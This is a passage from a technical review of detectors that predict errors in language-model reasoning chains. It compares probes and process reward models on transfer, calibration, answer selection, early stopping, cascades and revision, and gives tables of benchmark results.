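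Some signals change direction between benchmarks. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, the entropy of the answer tokens had a ROC-AUC of 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME, so a rule learned on MATH-500 would rank AIME answers backwards. Combining signals didn't solve this problem. Althoubi trained a linear detector on six signals from MATH-500. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone over all five benchmarks, but no higher on the four it had not seen in training.

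Transfer between similar tasks can work well. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a probe used during a chain to decide whether the model should give up on the question. A probe trained on GSM8K, with its threshold unchanged, did almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on them. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse but still beat every baseline. The paper concludes that the probe detects general properties of the hidden states. Those properties could include how hard a problem is for the model, which would also transfer between kinds of mathematics.

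Following a probe's score through the reasoning chain helps most when the probe itself transfers badly. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared their trajectory features with a single probe score in 112 combinations of training data, test data and model. The features did better in 89 combinations and significantly worse in 14. They improved on the single score in every combination where its ROC-AUC was below 0.70, but the average gain was zero where it was above 0.80. Part of this pattern is automatic, since a ROC-AUC that is low by chance leaves more room for improvement.

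### Another language model

Detectors that read text are the easiest to move between models. The step classifier in *TRACES*, trained on chains from one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, had a macro-F1 of 0.73 to 0.81 on chains from Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B. It identifies types of steps, such as verification, rather than errors. Verification steps may occur for different reasons in a model that produces them often than in one that rarely does, so the same step labels can relate differently to errors.

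Althoubi tested how well the six-signal detector transfers between model families. Each cell gives the ROC-AUC on the four new benchmarks, followed by the calibration error.

| Trained on | Tested on Gemma-3 | Tested on Olmo-3 | Tested on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.819 / 0.148 | 0.837 / 0.343 | 0.728 / 0.142 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.813 / 0.264 | 0.870 / 0.097 | 0.843 / 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.806 / 0.189 | 0.864 / 0.097 | 0.843 / 0.099 |

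Detectors applied to another model's reasoning chains mostly still ranked them well, but their probabilities were often poorly calibrated. The detector trained on Gemma-3 ranked Olmo-3 chains almost as well as the detector trained on Olmo-3, but its probabilities were off by 0.34 on average. A threshold chosen for Gemma-3 would therefore accept too many or too few Olmo-3 chains.

The weight on the answer's log-probability also varied between models. For Qwen3-8B, it was negative with reasoning on and positive with reasoning off, even with the same parameters. Althoubi infers that higher confidence in the answer predicts an error when reasoning is on. The weight is weak evidence for this because it measures only what log-probability adds to the other five signals, and it comes from one fit with no uncertainty interval.

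Hidden states are harder to transfer because each model has its own coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace the coordinates with angles. Every model reads the same 300 example problems, called *anchors*. The input to the probe is the angle between a chain's hidden states, joined across all layers, and those of each anchor:

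angle(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

Suppose a chain's vector is (1, 0) and two anchors have the vectors (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are at 45° and 90° to the chain. If another model represents all three with the same vectors rotated by a quarter turn, the coordinates change but the angles don't, so the same probe still works. Real models differ by more than a rotation, and Bakker and Louizos tested how much of the signal remains.

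They trained probes on four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution to a MATH problem, whether it would be correct. For each transfer, they chose the source probe that did best on the other labelled models, without using labels from the target. The table gives ROC-AUC for probes trained only on MATH.

| Probe | Tested on MATH-500 | Tested on GSM8K |
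|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, same model | 0.779 | 0.630 |
| Anchored probe, same model | 0.818 | 0.753 |
| Anchored probe from another model | 0.780 | 0.705 |

The transferred probe matched an ordinary probe trained on the target model and did better on GSM8K. At a strict threshold, transfer reduced performance more than the ROC-AUC indicates. With the threshold set to accept 10% of wrong MATH-500 solutions, the anchored probe accepted 49.1% of correct ones on the model it was trained on, but 38.7% after transfer.

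Transfer to GPT-OSS-20B failed, with a ROC-AUC of 0.524, close to chance. A probe trained on that model's own chains reached about 0.785, so the signal was present but in a form that the other models' probes couldn't detect. In separate tests on safety data, Bakker and Louizos found no reliable way to predict from the geometry alone whether a transfer would work. Anyone who moves a probe to a new model therefore needs some labelled chains from that model to check it.

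The anchored probe may transfer mainly because it detects how hard a problem is. It did as well after 64 tokens (0.813) as after 256 (0.809), and problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Bakker and Louizos didn't compare attempts at the same problem or include a question-only baseline.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a service produces 1,000 reasoning chains, 10% of which are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong chains and 27% of the right ones. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.85 can achieve roughly these rates if the scores in both groups follow bell curves.

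| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong chains | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right chains | 243 | 657 | 900 |
| Total | 323 | 677 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 323 flags (25%) are correct. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 27% to about 9%. The flags are still useful for choosing which chains to review. A reviewer who reads only the flagged chains, about a third of the total, finds 80% of the errors, and the error rate among the passed chains is 3%.

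Whether 3% is low enough depends on the costs of checks and missed errors. If a check costs c, a missed error costs L and a check always finds the error, checking a chain is worthwhile when its probability of being wrong exceeds c/L. If a check costs $1 and a missed error costs $20, the cut-off is 5%, so it makes sense to check only the flagged chains. If a missed error costs $50, the cut-off is 2%, and even the passed chains are worth checking on average. Applying this rule to individual chains requires calibrated probabilities, but a reviewer who can read only 100 chains can choose the 100 with the highest scores without calibration.

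### A small probe against large reward models

Process reward models can score reasoning chains from any language model, but running them takes a lot of compute. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, tested whether a probe with fewer than 10 million parameters could replace them. The probe reads hidden states from all layers, passes them through one small transformer layer, averages the result over a step's tokens and outputs the probability that the step is correct.

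Ni and colleagues trained it on about 32,000 reasoning chains that Qwen3-8B wrote for 10,800 mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself labelled the steps, with access to the reference answers. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for wrong steps, averaged over three mathematics sets and over five sets of planning tasks and general questions.

| Detector | Parameters | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | Time for 500 MATH solutions |
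|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | none | 0.129 | 0.368 | n/a |
| Probability of the text | none | 0.174 | 0.418 | n/a |
| Skywork-PRM | 1.5 billion | 0.281 | 0.426 | 17 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7 billion | 0.514 | 0.595 | 34 s |
| Probe, DeepSeek-R1 labels | under 10 million | 0.488 | 0.639 | 13 s |
| Probe, Qwen3-8B labels | under 10 million | 0.498 | 0.667 | 14 s |

The probe nearly matched the best reward model on mathematics and beat it on other subjects, although neither had training data from those subjects. Ni and colleagues used samples from both sets of general questions to choose which version of the probe to keep, so those sets were not entirely new to it. On the planning tasks, which are a cleaner test, the probe with Qwen3-8B labels led by 0.04 to 0.09.

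The probe did less well against the reward model on reasoning chains from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, a larger model that reasons at length. On mathematics, the probe's area under the curve was 0.631 and the reward model's was 0.748. On the other subjects, the probe kept a small lead, 0.558 to 0.532.

The 7-billion-parameter reward model has over 700 times as many parameters as the probe but took only 2.6 times as long. Several other reward models took more than five minutes, and one with 1.5 billion parameters took over eight, which Ni and colleagues attribute partly to differences in software. Each new language model also needs its own probe, which takes about four hours to train on a single GPU. The paper gives two figures for the additional cost of labelling, 200 dollars and more than 2,000 dollars.

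### Choosing among sampled answers

To choose an answer from several attempts at a question, a detector only has to rank those attempts correctly. Adding 0.2 to every score would not change the ranking, so the detector needs neither calibrated scores nor a threshold.

Ni and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write five or ten chains per question and kept the answer from the highest-scoring chain. Averaged over eight data sets, accuracy was 59.8% for a single chain, 61.5% with the best reward models and 61.9–62.8% across four versions of the probe. A perfect selector would have reached 72.1%, so the best probe achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

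Of the four versions, the one with the lowest score for detecting wrong steps was the best at choosing answers. This fits the difference between the two tasks, since the detection scores compare steps from many questions, but the versions were too close to show much. Simple alternatives were competitive. Majority voting got 97.6% on GSM8K, within the probes' range of 96.1–97.8%, but did worse than the probes on both sets of general questions. For Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, the probe averaged 60.6% over five data sets, the same as choosing the chain with the highest probability, while the best reward model got 63.0%.

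Scores can also serve as weights in a vote, as with NeuralConf. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight model configurations and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat plain majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. The tests had little power, because weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases. In the remaining 1.5%, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The average gain was small, at 0.6 percentage points on the 90 AIME problems and 0.15 on MATH-500.

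Voting works only if wrong answers differ from one another. Althoubi measured this with a *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a model gives the wrong answers 7, 7, 7 and 9, three of the six pairs match and the index is 0.5. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the index was 0.379 with reasoning off and 0.509 with it on. The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons of this kind.

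Reasoning therefore makes a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer when it is wrong, but it also makes errors less frequent. The share of problems with at most three right answers out of eight fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. On MATH-500 the two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors both with and without reasoning.

### Stopping early

An early-stopping rule compares the score with a threshold many times during one chain, so it has many chances to accept a wrong answer. If a model proposes five wrong answers before the right one, and the detector independently accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 10%, the rule stops too soon in about 41% of such chains (1 − 0.9⁵). A threshold that looks strict for a single answer may therefore be too loose for a long chain.

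Zhang and colleagues stopped a reasoning chain when a probe judged an intermediate answer correct. Belkhiter and colleagues instead used their text classifiers, trained on chains from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, to count steps of one kind, such as verification or self-reflection. When the count exceeded a limit, they stopped the chain and gave the model up to 100 tokens to answer. They used training questions to choose the kind of step and the limit separately for each model and data set, then measured the results on test questions.

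Across three models and five data sets, this stopping rule saved 20–50% of the tokens, while accuracy ranged from 2% higher to 12% lower. On training questions it matched or beat a rule that stops after a fixed number of tokens. Asking the models to be brief saved 20–60% and worked particularly well for QwQ-32B. The classifiers don't judge whether an answer is right, so much of the saving probably comes from cutting the checking these models often do after they have found the answer. Belkhiter and colleagues applied the rule to finished chains, so the savings don't account for the time needed to run the classifiers during generation.

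### Sending doubtful steps to a stronger checker

In a cascade, a detector that takes little compute scores every case and passes only the doubtful ones to a detector that takes more. Ranking and the threshold both matter, because the first detector has to score most errors above the threshold for the second to check them.

Ni and colleagues tested a cascade in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored a step only if the probe estimated the step's risk to be above a threshold. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for wrong steps. ProofNet consists of undergraduate-level proofs.

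| Checker | MATH | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0.514 | 0.260 |
| Reward model alone | 0.585 | 0.301 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.1 | 0.601 | 0.303 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.2 | 0.590 | 0.273 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.234 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the cascade matched the reward model on MATH and skipped 56% of its evaluations, but on ProofNet it did worse than the probe alone. A threshold of 0.1 was safe on both sets but skipped only 31% of the evaluations on ProofNet. A user who chose the threshold on MATH and then used it on proofs would lose accuracy without any warning.

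The saving in time is also smaller than 56%. The probe took 13 seconds for 500 MATH solutions and this reward model took 37. If the reward model's time falls in proportion to the steps it skips, the cascade takes about 13 + 0.44 × 37 = 29 seconds. It may take longer, because the reward model still has to process the earlier steps to score a later one.

Routing whole questions can also fail. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding that used confidence to choose among three model tiers. This routing reached an accuracy of 0.36, while sending every question to the middle tier reached 0.40.

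### Acting on a flag

A system can also respond to a flag by having the model revise its work, but revision can make right answers wrong, so the outcome depends on the revision as well as the detector. In the example with 323 flagged chains, suppose revision corrects 40% of the 80 wrong ones, or 32 chains. If it also makes more than about 13% of the 243 right ones wrong, overall accuracy falls.

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, tested a system in which a model asked a question about its own reasoning when a probe predicted that the chain would probably fail. A second copy of the model answered, and the first copy rewrote the doubtful step. They found that this was as likely to harm a correct chain as to rescue a wrong one. In the version that also used a reward model to pick the steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B without its thinking mode rose from 90.6% to 93.1% on GSM8K,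 but fell from 86.6% to 85.6% on MATH-500 and from 36.7% to 30.0% on 30 AIME problems. Most of these differences are within the margin of error.

Luo and colleagues describe the probe as reasonably well calibrated, with Brier scores from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.121 for the largest. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If 90% of chains are right, predicting 90% for every chain gives a score of 0.09. Without comparing the probe to this kind of constant prediction on each data set, we can't conclude from its Brier scores that it could identify which chains needed revision. The weak results could therefore come from the probe's selection of chains as well as from the revisions.
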